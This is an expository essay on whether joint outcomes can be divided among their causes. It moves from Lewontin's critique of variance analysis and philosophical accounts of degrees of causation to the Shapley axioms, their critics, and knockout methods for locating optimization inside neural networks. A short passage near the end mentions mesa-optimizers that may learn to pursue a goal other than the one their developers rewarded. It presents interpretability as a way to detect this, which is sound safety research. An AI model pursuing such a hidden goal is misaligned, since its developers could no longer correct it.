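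Even if nearly every neuron has a single describable function, neurons will be hard to use as the players in a Shapley analysis. One thousand random orders of 286,000 neurons require about 286 million scores. Computing them would take about 27 years at three seconds per score, the time assumed for the experts in Mixtral. An investigator therefore has to group the neurons, or first narrow them down to those that matter for one task.

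## Whether a joint outcome can be divided among its causes

Even if an investigator solved all these problems and knew the true score of every coalition, it would still be unclear what the shares calculated from those scores mean. The torch's batteries have Shapley values of 1/2 each, which could be a fact about how the torch works or only the result of a rule for splitting credit that people could have chosen differently. Biologists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether anyone can say how much each of several causes contributed to one result.

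### Bricks and mortar

The best-known example is in the biologist Richard Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974). If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. The first pair of men is like the pumps, and the second pair is like the batteries.

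Lewontin thinks it is equally absurd to ask how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment. Geneticists had replaced this with a question they could answer, which was how much of the variation in height across a population goes with differences in genes and how much with differences in environment. Their technique, analysis of variance, resembles the variance indices that engineers use for models. Lewontin objects that the answer describes one population in the conditions where it lives, and does not show how genes and environment produce height.

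A made-up example shows the problem. Two varieties of a plant grow to these heights, in centimetres, in a cool field and a warm one:

| | Cool field | Warm field |
|---|---|---|
| Variety 1 | 50 | 70 |
| Variety 2 | 30 | 90 |

Half the plants in each field belong to each variety. The division of the variance then depends on how many plants grow in each field:

| Plants in the cool field | Due to variety | Due to field | Due to interaction |
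|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 26% | 59% | 15% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The varieties differ by 20 cm in each field, but when the plants are split evenly between the fields, both varieties average 60 cm, so variety seems not to matter. When all the plants are in the cool field, variety explains all the variance, but moving any plant to the warm field would still make it taller. Lewontin's practical concern was that people were citing the high heritability of human traits, meaning the large share of variance associated with genetic differences, as evidence that changing the environment would do little.

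The percentages do not even show what would happen to the variance if someone removed one of its sources. With the plants split evenly, the variance is 500, and none of it is due to variety. But the variance would rise to 900 if the farmer sowed only variety 2, and fall to 100 with only variety 1.

The table of heights stays the same however many plants grow in each field. Lewontin calls such a table a norm of reaction and considers it the real object of study. It corresponds to the table of coalition scores in a knockout study. He allows one exception, where the effects of genes and environment add together. If variety 1 were 20 cm taller than variety 2 in both fields, that difference would hold for any mixture of fields, although the percentages of variance would still change. He doubts that such cases are common. In experiments on fruit fly larvae at three temperatures, most genotypes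 survived better at some temperatures than at others, and the best genotype at one temperature was often not the best at another.

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's own examples do not clearly separate effects from the measurable factors behind them. In the plant example, the warm field might also be wetter or have better soil. Even a complete table of heights would not show which of these factors makes the plants taller.

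### Causes that add up

*Apportioning causal responsibility*, a 1988 essay by Sober (2010), begins with a case where a joint outcome can be divided among its causes. Gravity and electricity both act on a particle, and a physicist can say which contributes more to its acceleration, because one law gives the gravitational force, another gives the electrical force, and the two forces add. If gravity alone would produce an acceleration of 6 units and electricity alone 4 units in the same direction, together they produce 10.

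Sober contrasts such forces with causes that interact. A plant needs both genes and an environment to grow at all. We can still ask whether a different field would have made the plant taller, but not how many centimetres of its height came from the field.

Whether causes add up also depends on which outcome is measured. Pump A moves 60 litres a minute and pump B moves 40, so their flows add up, and their shares of the total are 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose instead that water is leaking into the cellar and the outcome is 1 if the water level falls and 0 otherwise. If 30 litres a minute leak in, either pump is enough, so the pumps are a backup pair. If 80 litres leak in, both are needed, so they are a series pair. Each pump's Shapley value is 1/2 in both cases. If 50 litres leak in, only pump A can lower the water level by itself, so A gets 1 and B gets 0. None of these shares matches the shares of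 the flow, although the pumps work the same way throughout.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, make a related distinction between causing more of an effect and being more of a cause of it. In one of their examples, two people each release ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake, but all but a drop of the second person's liquid evaporates. The first person caused more of the pollution, and we can say so by dividing the pollution without dividing the causation. But if two people together cause a death, neither has caused more of the death than the other.

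### Measures of contribution

Some philosophers think that causes can contribute to different degrees even when the effect has no parts to count. Robert Northcott extended Lewontin's criticism in *Can ANOVA measure causal strength?* (2008) and proposed a different measure, which compares the actual effect with what would have happened if the cause had been different and everything else had stayed the same. A plant of variety 2 in the cool field would have been 60 cm taller in the warm field, regardless of the other plants. In a knockout study, this measure is the deficit.

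Kaiserman (2016), in *Causal Contribution*, denies that causation comes in degrees, but argues that several causes can contribute to an effect to different extents. Baron and colleagues illustrate this with two people who together surround a tree. Neither surrounds it more than the other, but one may contribute more to surrounding it. Kaiserman measures contributions using probabilities, and Baron and colleagues class this as a measure of how close each cause comes to being sufficient. In a forest fire started by lightning, the lightning comes close to being sufficient, but oxygen does not, because it is always present and forests rarely burn.

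In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) give the example of three walkers who lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, although two would have been enough. Removing any one walker would have changed nothing, so a test that removes one walker at a time would imply that none of them caused the rescue. Braham and van Hees instead list every set of actions that would have been sufficient. For each person, they count the sets that would no longer be sufficient without that person, then divide that count by the sum of everyone's counts. Each walker has a count of two, so each gets 1/3.

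For the exit sign, the lamp has a count of three and each power supply has a count of one, so the shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Both rules use the same scores, give the two supplies equal shares and produce a total of 1. They differ only in how they weight the coalitions, and further tests of the sign could not show which weights are right. Braham and van Hees chose not to use the Shapley value mainly because they reject its axiom about sums of scores.

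Their shares also depend on what counts as one cause. Suppose one firm dumps 2 litres of poison into a river, another dumps half a litre, and 1 litre is enough to kill the fish. If each firm's dumping counts as a single action, the first firm gets all the credit, because the second firm's poison is never needed to complete a sufficient set. Braham and van Hees instead treat each half litre as a separate action. Any two of the five half litres would kill the fish, so each gets 1/5, and the firms get 4/5 and 1/5, the same as their shares of the poison. Similarly, dividing the pumps' flow into portions of 20 litres a minute gives shares of 0.6 and 0.4.

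### Two criteria that conflict

In *More of a Cause?*, Sartorio (2020) argues that causal contributions only appear to come in degrees. If they did come in degrees, we could measure them by how close each cause comes to being necessary for the outcome, or by how close it comes to being sufficient. Both criteria are plausible, but they can conflict, and we have no principled way to choose between them.

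In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio describes a bean dish flavoured with cilantro. The cook uses black beans, but any other beans in the pantry would have done, whereas nothing could have replaced the cilantro. The beans contribute more by the standard of sufficiency, because they make up most of the dish, but the cilantro contributes more by the standard of necessity. Sartorio concludes that it makes no sense to ask which contributed more overall.

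Sartorio also compares two pairs of assassins, as Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, recount. In one pair, either bullet would have killed the victim. In the other, the victim dies only because both bullets hit. These are a backup pair and a series pair. The table applies the measures to the pumps, batteries and hooks, taking a part's score by itself as the measure of sufficiency:

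| System | Necessity (deficit) | Sufficiency (score alone) | Braham and van Hees | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive pair (pumps) | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Series pair (batteries) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Backup pair (hooks) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

All the measures agree about the pumps, at least if Braham and van Hees's method counts portions of the flow. For the batteries and the hooks, necessity and sufficiency give opposite answers. In each of these two-part systems, the Shapley value is the average of the two criteria, so it settles Sartorio's conflict by weighting them equally. Sartorio could reply that this average is just one more criterion, and that nothing about the torch requires equal weights.

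The bean dish shows how much can depend on the weights. If beans add 0.7 to the quality of the dish and cilantro adds 0.3, and the pantry also contains pinto beans that could replace the black beans, the two kinds of beans share the 0.7 equally. The black beans then get 0.35, slightly more than the cilantro. With a third kind of beans in the pantry, the black beans get only 0.23, less than the cilantro. The ranking has reversed, although the dish on the table is the same. *Causal Contribution in War* (Beebee and Kaiserman 2020) defends degrees of contribution and accepts that these can depend on things outside the action itself. This may be acceptable in a knockout study, because the backups belong to the system under investigation, but it is stranger in an account of what these particular beans did for this dinner.

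Baron and colleagues add that there are many more than two criteria. They imagine that one co-author of a paper had the idea without which nobody would have written it, another put in most of the hours, and a third wrote most of the words. Each of these facts matters for some purpose, such as deciding whom to thank or who should do the revisions. They argue that once we know these facts, a "degree of causation" explains nothing further.

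They also argue that no method could combine all the criteria into one overall ranking. They rely on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that no way of merging several rankings into one can meet a few reasonable conditions at once. For example, the overall ranking must put X above Y if every criterion does, and no single criterion can always decide the result. But Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out averaging numbers on a common scale. All the coalition scores in a knockout study share a scale, while ideas, hours and words do not. The argument therefore seems weaker against Shapley values, though someone still has to justify the weights used in the average.

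Baron and colleagues are also concerned only with single events, such as one death. They accept that one kind of cause can be stronger than another in general, as smoking may be a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity. Most knockout studies average over many runs, so their claims are closer to these general ones. But averaging does not help divide the outcome between the torch's batteries, because the torch needs both every time someone switches it on.

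### Replies from psychology and science

Illari and colleagues reply that degrees of causation do not need a unique measure to be useful. They agree that such degrees cannot determine how much moral responsibility each person bears. But scientists often face so many causes that they have to decide which to examine first. One map of the influences on obesity contains 108 factors and about 300 links between them. A list of everything that contributes would be little help in working out why obesity rose in a particular town.

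They also point to experiments in which people readily rate causes by degree. Baron and colleagues suggest that these ratings may only reflect how sure people are that something was a cause at all. But in one experiment that both papers cite, some participants were completely confident that a cause was weak.

Some of these results concern series and backup pairs, such as a game in which a player rolls a six, tosses heads and wins a prize. People rate the six as more of a cause than the heads if the game requires both, but rate the heads higher if either would have been enough. If the six and the heads are treated as parts that can be present or absent, each gets a Shapley value of 1/2 in both games. Dividing the variance comes closer to people's judgments, since the six gets about 68% when the game requires both and 21% when either is enough. This suggests that the ratings depend partly on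 how often each event happens in general, as Lewontin's percentages depend on how many plants grow in each field. The experiments are good evidence that people think of causes in degrees, but not that these are the degrees a knockout study calculates.

### A fact about the torch or a rule for sharing credit

A Shapley value is a testable fact in one narrow sense. If someone put the two batteries into the torch in a random order many times, each battery would turn on the light in about half of the trials. But the claim that half of the light is due to battery A seems to mean more than this, and it is hard to find an observation that would disprove it.

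Measuring the flow from each hose would settle a disagreement about the pumps' shares, but there is no such test for the torch. One person might give each battery half the credit, while another gives all of it to whichever battery went in last. They can agree about what happens after every possible knockout, so their disagreement is about how to divide the credit rather than how the torch works.

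The batteries' symmetry does not settle the division either, because it requires only that the shares be equal, and shares of 1 and 1 or 0 and 0 would also be equal. The shares are 1/2 only if they must also add up to the whole outcome. Lewontin's example of the bricks and mortar is an objection to this second requirement, which assumes that the wall consists of one man's part and another man's part. For causes that interact, the division into 1/2 and 1/2 is therefore best understood as a convention applied to facts. The facts are the coalition scores, and the convention is the choice of weights and of a total that the shares must match.

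A convention can still be useful. Baron and colleagues quote a later remark by Kaiserman that no measure is better than the others independently of its applications. Illari and colleagues similarly accept conflicting measures as long as they help people understand or change something.

Dividing money is the clearest application. If two people each own one of the batteries and charge for the light, the amounts they receive must add up to the takings, and they need a rule both can accept. Blame is different because it need not add up to a fixed total. If two firms each dump enough poison to kill the fish, both rules give each firm 1/2. If a third firm does the same, each share falls to 1/3, but it would be odd if the first two firms became less guilty because another had joined them. Braham and van Hees accept that responsibility need not be divided in this way. They also describe a junior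 officer who orders soldiers to execute a prisoner while a senior officer, who could have overruled the order, stays silent. Their measure gives the officers equal shares, but they consider the senior officer more responsible.

Shares can also help researchers decide where to look first in a system with hundreds or thousands of parts. The ranking does not have to be uniquely correct for this purpose, because researchers can test it with more knockouts. Ghorbani and Zou tested theirs by removing the top-ranked filters from an image classifier together, and its accuracy collapsed. Researchers can also compare the same parts' shares before and after training to see which contributions have changed, provided that they use the same rule, outcome score and kind of knockout both times.

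Shares are much less useful for predicting what a particular change will do. An engineer who wants to know whether the exit sign will stay lit during a power cut needs the score with only the lamp and the battery working, which is 1, rather than the mains supply's share, which is 1/6. Lewontin made a similar judgment about analysis of variance, granting that a refined version could help predict how fast selection would change a population, but not which changes to the environment would help people.

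## Whether the Shapley axioms suit system components

People who accept that dividing an outcome is a convention may still want the best convention. The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies all four of its axioms. Shapley wrote those axioms for people sharing winnings, so each needs a new justification when the shares go to genes, brain regions or neurons.

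### Adding up to the outcome

The efficiency axiom requires Shapley values to sum to the total. This suits partners who have earned 100 together and must divide all of it, but a torch has no earnings to divide among its parts. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, see no clear reason why the importance of a statistical model's inputs should add up, especially when the inputs interact. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. Unlike a deficit, which describes one situation, a Shapley value averages over so many situations that it doesn't describe any one of them.

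*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) defends the axiom because the shares are meant to break down the model's actual output, so they should add up to it exactly. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, consider it the only one of the axioms that matters for explaining models, because it ties the shares to the quantity under study. But the axiom rules out very little. They describe a family of rules that average over orders with unequal weights, and the shares add up under all of them. In the torch example, the shares add up whether the last battery gets all the credit or each battery gets half.

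The score of the whole system may also be the wrong total to divide, because the full set of components is not always the best set. *Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem when Shapley values are used to decide which inputs a model should keep. One example, based on a shared taxi, has shares of 1, 3 and 6. These are the shares if three inputs score 3, 7 and 10 on their own and any set scores as much as its best member. The third input alone scores as much as the full set, yet the other two get 4 of the 10 points. That is reasonable if they are backups in case the third fails, but misleading for someone choosing the smallest set that works.

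### Interchangeable parts and parts that change nothing

Giving interchangeable partners equal shares prevents anyone from being paid less because of who they are. Parts of a machine count as interchangeable if swapping them in the table of scores leaves it unchanged, even if they do different jobs. A torch needs both its battery and its bulb, so the two are interchangeable in this sense and each gets 1/2, although the battery supplies the energy and the bulb turns it into light.

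Frye and colleagues dropped the symmetry axiom so they could credit a lever and not the valve it moves. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) consider it a significant limitation that, without this axiom, the shares depend on how much the investigator already knows about the causes. A better defence of equal shares is that the scores contain no information about roles, so any unequal division must rely on information from another source. On this view, equal shares reflect a lack of further information and do not show that the parts do the same thing.

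The axiom that a part that changes nothing gets zero is hard to dispute, for partners or for machines. But a part that gets zero can still change the outcome. Suppose both switches of the staircase light are down and the light is off, and treat flipping a switch as adding a part. Flipping either switch turns the light on, and flipping both leaves it off. Each switch adds 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0, even though flipping it always turns the light on or off.

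### Sums and logarithms

Additivity requires a part's share of the sum of two scores to equal its share of the first plus its share of the second. Partners who own two businesses, for example, would each receive the same total whether they settled the accounts together or separately. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two", which concern interchangeable players and players who change nothing.

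They accept that it gives sensible results for a model that adds its inputs, but argue that for a model that multiplies its inputs, Shapley values are no more informative than equal shares for every input that matters. Suppose a model multiplies two independent inputs that each average zero. If the inputs are 10 and 0.5, the output is 5 and each input gets 2.5, because fixing either input alone leaves the expected output at zero.

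The two inputs would get different shares if the investigator scored the logarithm of the output and counted a missing input as 1. The first would get log 10, which is positive, and the second log 0.5, which is negative. Taking logarithms can even reverse a ranking. Suppose three genes affect how much a single cell multiplies in a day, and a biologist can score either the number of cells or the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells.

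| Working genes | Cells | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| A | 8 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 16 | 4 |
| A and C | 16 | 4 |
| B and C | 32 | 5 |
| A, B and C | 64 | 6 |

The Shapley values of A, B and C are 17.8, 22.8 and 22.3 cells, but 2.5, 2 and 1.5 doublings. Gene A moves from last place to first. Without C, A produces two more doublings than B, but this is a difference of only 6 cells. With C, B produces one more doubling than A, which is a difference of 16 cells. (In a two-part system the ranking can't change, because the part that scores more alone always gets the larger share.)

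The axioms, including additivity, apply only after the biologist has chosen an outcome, and cells and doublings are different outcomes. Neither the genes nor the axioms determine which to use, so a ranking of components is much more convincing if it holds on every scale that a researcher might reasonably have chosen.

Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, a working paper that preceded the 1985 proof, drops additivity and instead requires that a player's share depend only on that player's marginal contributions. Suppose someone replaces the 40-litre pump B with a 90-litre one. An equal division would raise A's share from 50 to 75 litres a minute, although A works as before. Young's condition rules this out. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) uses Young's theorem to prove that Shapley values are the only suitable shares for explaining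 a model's predictions.

Young's condition seems more natural for a machine than additivity does. But it doesn't help with the logarithm, because changing the scale changes the marginal contributions. It also assumes that contributions should be measured as differences in the score, while a biologist might care more about ratios.

### Splitting one part into two

Each battery in the torch has a Shapley value of 1/2. Suppose battery B contains two cells in one casing, and the torch needs both. If the investigator counts the cells as separate parts, the torch has three indispensable parts and each gets 1/3. Battery A's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and battery B's rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the torch has not changed.

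The effect depends on how the parts interact. Here each part B consists of two halves that work only together:

| System | Share of A, B whole | Share of A, B split | Share of A, B split but grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive pair (pumps) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Series pair (batteries) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Backup pair (hooks) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Brake pair (silencer A, fan B) | +1/2 | +1/3 | +1/2 |

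In the pump example, neither half of B does anything without the other, but this does not affect A. Splitting a part raises its total share if the part is indispensable and lowers it if the part is a backup. A brain region could therefore gain or lose credit because one atlas divides it more finely than another.

Kumar and colleagues describe a similar problem with copies. Suppose a model uses inputs A and B, and a third input, C, always has the same value as B. Counting C as a separate input can change the shares of both A and B without changing the model's predictions. In the exit sign, for example, adding the battery to the mains raises the lamp's share from 1/2 to 2/3. The two supplies then share 1/3, less than the mains had alone. Kumar and colleagues point out that if B is a sensitive characteristic such as race and C is a perfect proxy for it, two fairness audits of the same model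 could report different influences for race, depending on whether they count C separately.

The last column of the table uses the Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977 for players who belong to groups. It averages only over orders in which the members of each group arrive together. For the torch with B split, four of the six orders qualify. A comes first in two of them and last in the other two. The last part to arrive turns on the light, so A gets 1/2 and each cell gets 1/4.

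The investigator must then decide what counts as a group instead of what counts as a part. If the investigator grouped A with one of B's cells, A would get 1/4 and B's other cell would get 1/2. The torch's casing makes one grouping obvious, but other systems have several reasonable ones. In the Space Invaders network, for example, one could group the connections by the neuron they leave or the neuron they enter.

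*Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) uses groups differently. It calculates Shapley values separately for the channels at each position in an image, against a fixed background, and the shares add up within each position. It proves that its way of combining these results conflicts with making the shares add up across the whole input. Respecting groups can therefore mean giving up the first axiom, unless one uses a rule designed to preserve it, such as the Owen value.

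### Coalitions that never occur

If three of five partners could run a business by themselves, what they could earn alone strengthens their claim to a larger share. A brain will never have to work with only two fifths of its regions, yet the Shapley value gives coalitions of that size as much weight as the nearly intact brain. Verdinelli and Wasserman likewise question why an input's importance should depend on every smaller model someone could have built.

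An alternative is to weight coalitions by how likely they are. Suppose every other part works with probability p, independently, and the investigator measures how much adding part i would raise the score on average. For the exit sign, the results are:

| Chance that each other part works | Lamp | Each supply | Sum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (deficit) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.9999 | 0.0099 | 1.02 |
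| 50% (Banzhaf value) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Average over all chances from 0 to 100% (Shapley value) | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1 |

The Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf used in the 1960s to measure voting power, gives every coalition the same weight. It drops the requirement that the shares add up to the total but keeps the other three axioms. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) places it in a larger family of weighted averages of marginal contributions. Every member of this family satisfies additivity and gives zero to a part that changes nothing, but in general the shares do not add up to the total.

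Without that requirement, a share can be easier to interpret. A Banzhaf value of 0.25 means that adding a supply turns on the sign in a quarter of the possible combinations of the other parts. Splitting a part is also less of a problem, though it can still change another part's value. In the torch, B's two cells get 1/4 each, so B's total stays at 1/2, but A falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

The coalitions that the Banzhaf value averages over are no closer to the working system, however. In a system of 256 parts, nearly all coalitions have between 104 and 152 parts working. In the string of 256 lamps that lights only if every lamp works, each lamp has a Banzhaf value of 1/2²⁵⁵, which is practically zero, compared with a Shapley value of 1/256.

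*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) considers only measures based on the smallest sufficient sets. This excludes the Shapley value, which also depends on other coalitions. The exit sign has two such sets, the lamp with the mains and the lamp with the battery, so the lamp belongs to both sets and each power supply belongs to one.

Kumar and colleagues object to averaging over so many comparisons because people explain things selectively. They cite beetles that grow long wings if kept at a certain temperature and have at least one of two mutations. If a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to explain its wings by the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. The scores are the same as the exit sign's, so the Shapley value also ranks temperature first, but it gives the two mutations a third of the credit between them. That may be an advantage for someone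 studying the beetle's genes. The right weights depend on the question. A researcher interested in how the intact system copes with one or two failures should give most of the weight to coalitions with one or two parts missing.

### Criticisms of the scores

The axioms determine how to combine coalition scores but not how to define them. Il Idrissi and colleagues stress that no rule for dividing credit can correct badly chosen scores. Fryer and colleagues found that the choice of scores mattered in their simulations. SAGE and SHAP both use the Shapley value, but SAGE, which divides a model's overall predictive performance, did better than SHAP, which divides individual predictions.

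Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) began the best-known dispute about misleading shares with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call an input relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee that prediction. One of their examples works like an alarm with three inputs, where a selector determines whether the alarm copies sensor 2 or sensor 3. The selector is set to sensor 2, which is off, so the alarm is silent. If unknown inputs are equally likely to be on or off, the Shapley values are −1/4 for the selector and −3/8 for sensor 2. Sensor 3, which is on, gets +1/8 even though the alarm ignores it.

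Sensor 3 gets credit because it would raise the chance of an alarm if nobody knew the selector's setting. This doesn't violate the axiom that parts that change nothing get no credit, since sensor 3 changes some of the scores. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, an irrelevant input can even rank above a relevant one.

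One reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that people introduced Shapley values to this field with the promise that an input with no influence on a prediction would get a value of zero. The promise holds only if "no influence" means no influence on any coalition score, and most users would not understand it that way.

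The critics first blamed the Shapley value itself. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls the use of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed, partly because it counts sets of inputs that it should exclude. By 2025 they had changed their diagnosis. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, attribute the problems entirely to the scores. One of their examples is a model with two inputs that can each be 0 or 1:

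| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, the output to be explained is 1, which occurs when both inputs are 1. Setting input 1 to 1 guarantees that output, whatever the value of input 2. But the average output is 0.5 if neither input is known, 1 if only input 1 is known and 1.5 if only input 2 is known. Input 1 therefore adds 0.5 if it comes first and −0.5 if it comes second, so its average share is 0. Input 2 adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its share is 0.5.

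Marques-Silva and colleagues keep the Shapley value but define v(S) as 1 if the inputs in S guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. Input 1 then gets 1 and input 2 gets 0, and no irrelevant input can get credit. This supports their view that the scores were at fault. But the new scores lose information about size, because an input that almost guarantees the output counts the same as an unrelated one.

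*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes separate axioms for the scores v(S). Under one of them, an input that affects neither the model's output nor how likely the data are has no effect on the scores. The axioms lead to a single definition of v(S), but anyone who accepts it has to defend these axioms as well as Shapley's.

### Shares as a guide to what a change would do

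Kumar and colleagues give an example in which a positive share could mislead someone about the effect of raising an input. The model's output is 2 − (x − 1)², where x is its only input. If x follows a standard normal distribution, the average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the input's share is +2. That person might conclude that a higher x would raise the output further, but 2 is already the maximum. No choice of weights could fix this problem, because with only one input, the requirement that shares add up fully determines the share.

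*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result. It covers SHAP and every other method that meets two conditions. The shares must add up, and when a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input must get the same share it would get if its function were the whole model. If the models under consideration are as flexible as ordinary neural networks, then for any share an input might get and any way the output might respond to small changes in that input, at least one of the models has both. Someone who knows only the share therefore can't be sure of doing better than guessing whether raising the input would raise the output.

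The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on eight standard datasets. In almost all the tests, SHAP performed about as well as guessing, both at finding which direction to change an input and at finding which inputs the output was sensitive to. Simpler methods that examine only small changes to the input, such as calculating the slope of the output, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

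Bilodeau and colleagues blame both the adding-up axiom and the scores. The shares must add up to the difference between the present output and the average output over a set of comparison cases, which may be very different from the present case. Their theorem is about inputs that vary continuously, so it doesn't apply directly to knockouts. But the torch and picture examples show that parts with equal shares can have very different deficits.

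They propose testing the change of interest directly instead. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's response to small changes in ten pixels more than 90% of the time, without false alarms, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that assigning credit to single inputs fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but that assigning credit to groups can succeed. Its networks learn the groups during training, whereas the Owen value requires someone to choose them in advance. The method works only for networks designed to make predictions from such groups, which excludes brains and most existing models.

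## Whether knockouts can locate optimization inside a network

Deficits and Shapley values measure how much a part contributes to an outcome. Some researchers instead want to know where inside a neural network the pursuit of a goal takes place. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) explain why this matters. A network may have learned to pursue a different goal from the one its developers rewarded, and understanding how it plans and represents its goal could help the developers notice and correct this.

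### Optimizing systems and internal search

*The ground of optimization* broadly defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, but moving billiard balls do not, because nudging one changes where they come to rest.

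The essay also describes a short program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 mid-run, the program still arrives at 1.414. An investigator who treated the guess as a component would find a deficit of 0, even though the whole calculation consists of changing that guess. Overwriting the guess with 0, a common replacement value in ablations, stops the program, because the program follows the slope of an error curve that is flat at 0. The essay is therefore wrong to claim that any number would do.

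Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced a narrower idea in 2019, the mesa-optimizer. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as an AI that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. They define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. The ball in the valley does not search in this sense, though it reaches its target.

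A part can be needed for good outcomes without doing any searching. Daniel Filan asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, since nobody could earn money without one. *The ground of optimization* replies that such questions generally have no answer, just as there is no answer to whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting". The essay allows that some systems do divide into an optimizer and the thing it optimizes, such as a robot moving a vase, but a growing tree has no such division. Experiments would have to show whether a particular neural network is more like the robot or the tree.

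### A thermostat with one part missing

A heating system has a sensor that measures the room's temperature, a comparator that checks the reading against a target of 20°C, a heater that the comparator switches on and off, and a power supply. Running the heater all the time would keep the room 30 degrees warmer than outdoors, so when it is 5°C outdoors, the comparator keeps the heater on half the time. The score is 1 if the room stays at 20°C and 0 otherwise.

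If removing any one of the four parts leaves the heater off, each part has a deficit of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/4, and every pair has an interaction term of +1/3. The parts are interchangeable in the table of scores, so no calculation from it can single out the comparator.

The table does not even show that the system regulates anything. An electric heater fixed at half power has a plug, a fuse, a switch and a heating element. It also keeps the room at 20°C when the outdoor temperature is 5°C, and it also fails if any of its four parts is missing, so its table of scores is the same as the thermostat's.

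The two systems behave differently when the weather changes. At −4°C outdoors, the thermostat keeps the heater on 80% of the time and the room stays at 20°C, while the room with the plain heater falls to 11°C. Changing the weather also makes knockouts more informative. If an investigator replaces the comparator's output with its average, so that the heater is on half the time whatever the weather, the deficit is 0 at 5°C outdoors. But the room falls to 11°C when it is −4°C outdoors and rises to 29°C when it is 14°C outdoors.

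Another test is to change the target. Turning the comparator's dial to 17°C makes the room settle at 17°C in any weather the heater can cope with, and so does a sensor that reads 3 degrees too high. Weakening the power supply so that the heater can add only 24 degrees leaves the target at 20°C and makes the heater run longer. This test therefore distinguishes the sensor and the comparator from the other parts, but not from each other.

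An investigator could also move a part to another system. The comparator could keep the water in a tank at a set level if it were connected to a float and a pump, whereas the heater would only heat whatever it was attached to.

These tests identify the comparator as the part that steers, but the comparator does not search. It compares two numbers without predicting what would happen if the heater stayed on. To show that a network searches, researchers also need evidence that it represents possible futures before it acts.

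### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a tree search, a separate program that explores possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search. The network chooses a move in a single pass. It is a transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, so they could look for information about a future move on the squares involved in that move.

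They started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move. They discarded those that Leela got wrong and those that a weaker network could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve the latter. This left 22,500. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on the third move, counting both players' moves.

In each puzzle, the researchers replaced the activity on one square in one layer with activity from a slightly altered position. The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activity in one of the later layers reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average, by as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 13% would. The most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, reduced the odds by an average equivalent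 to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

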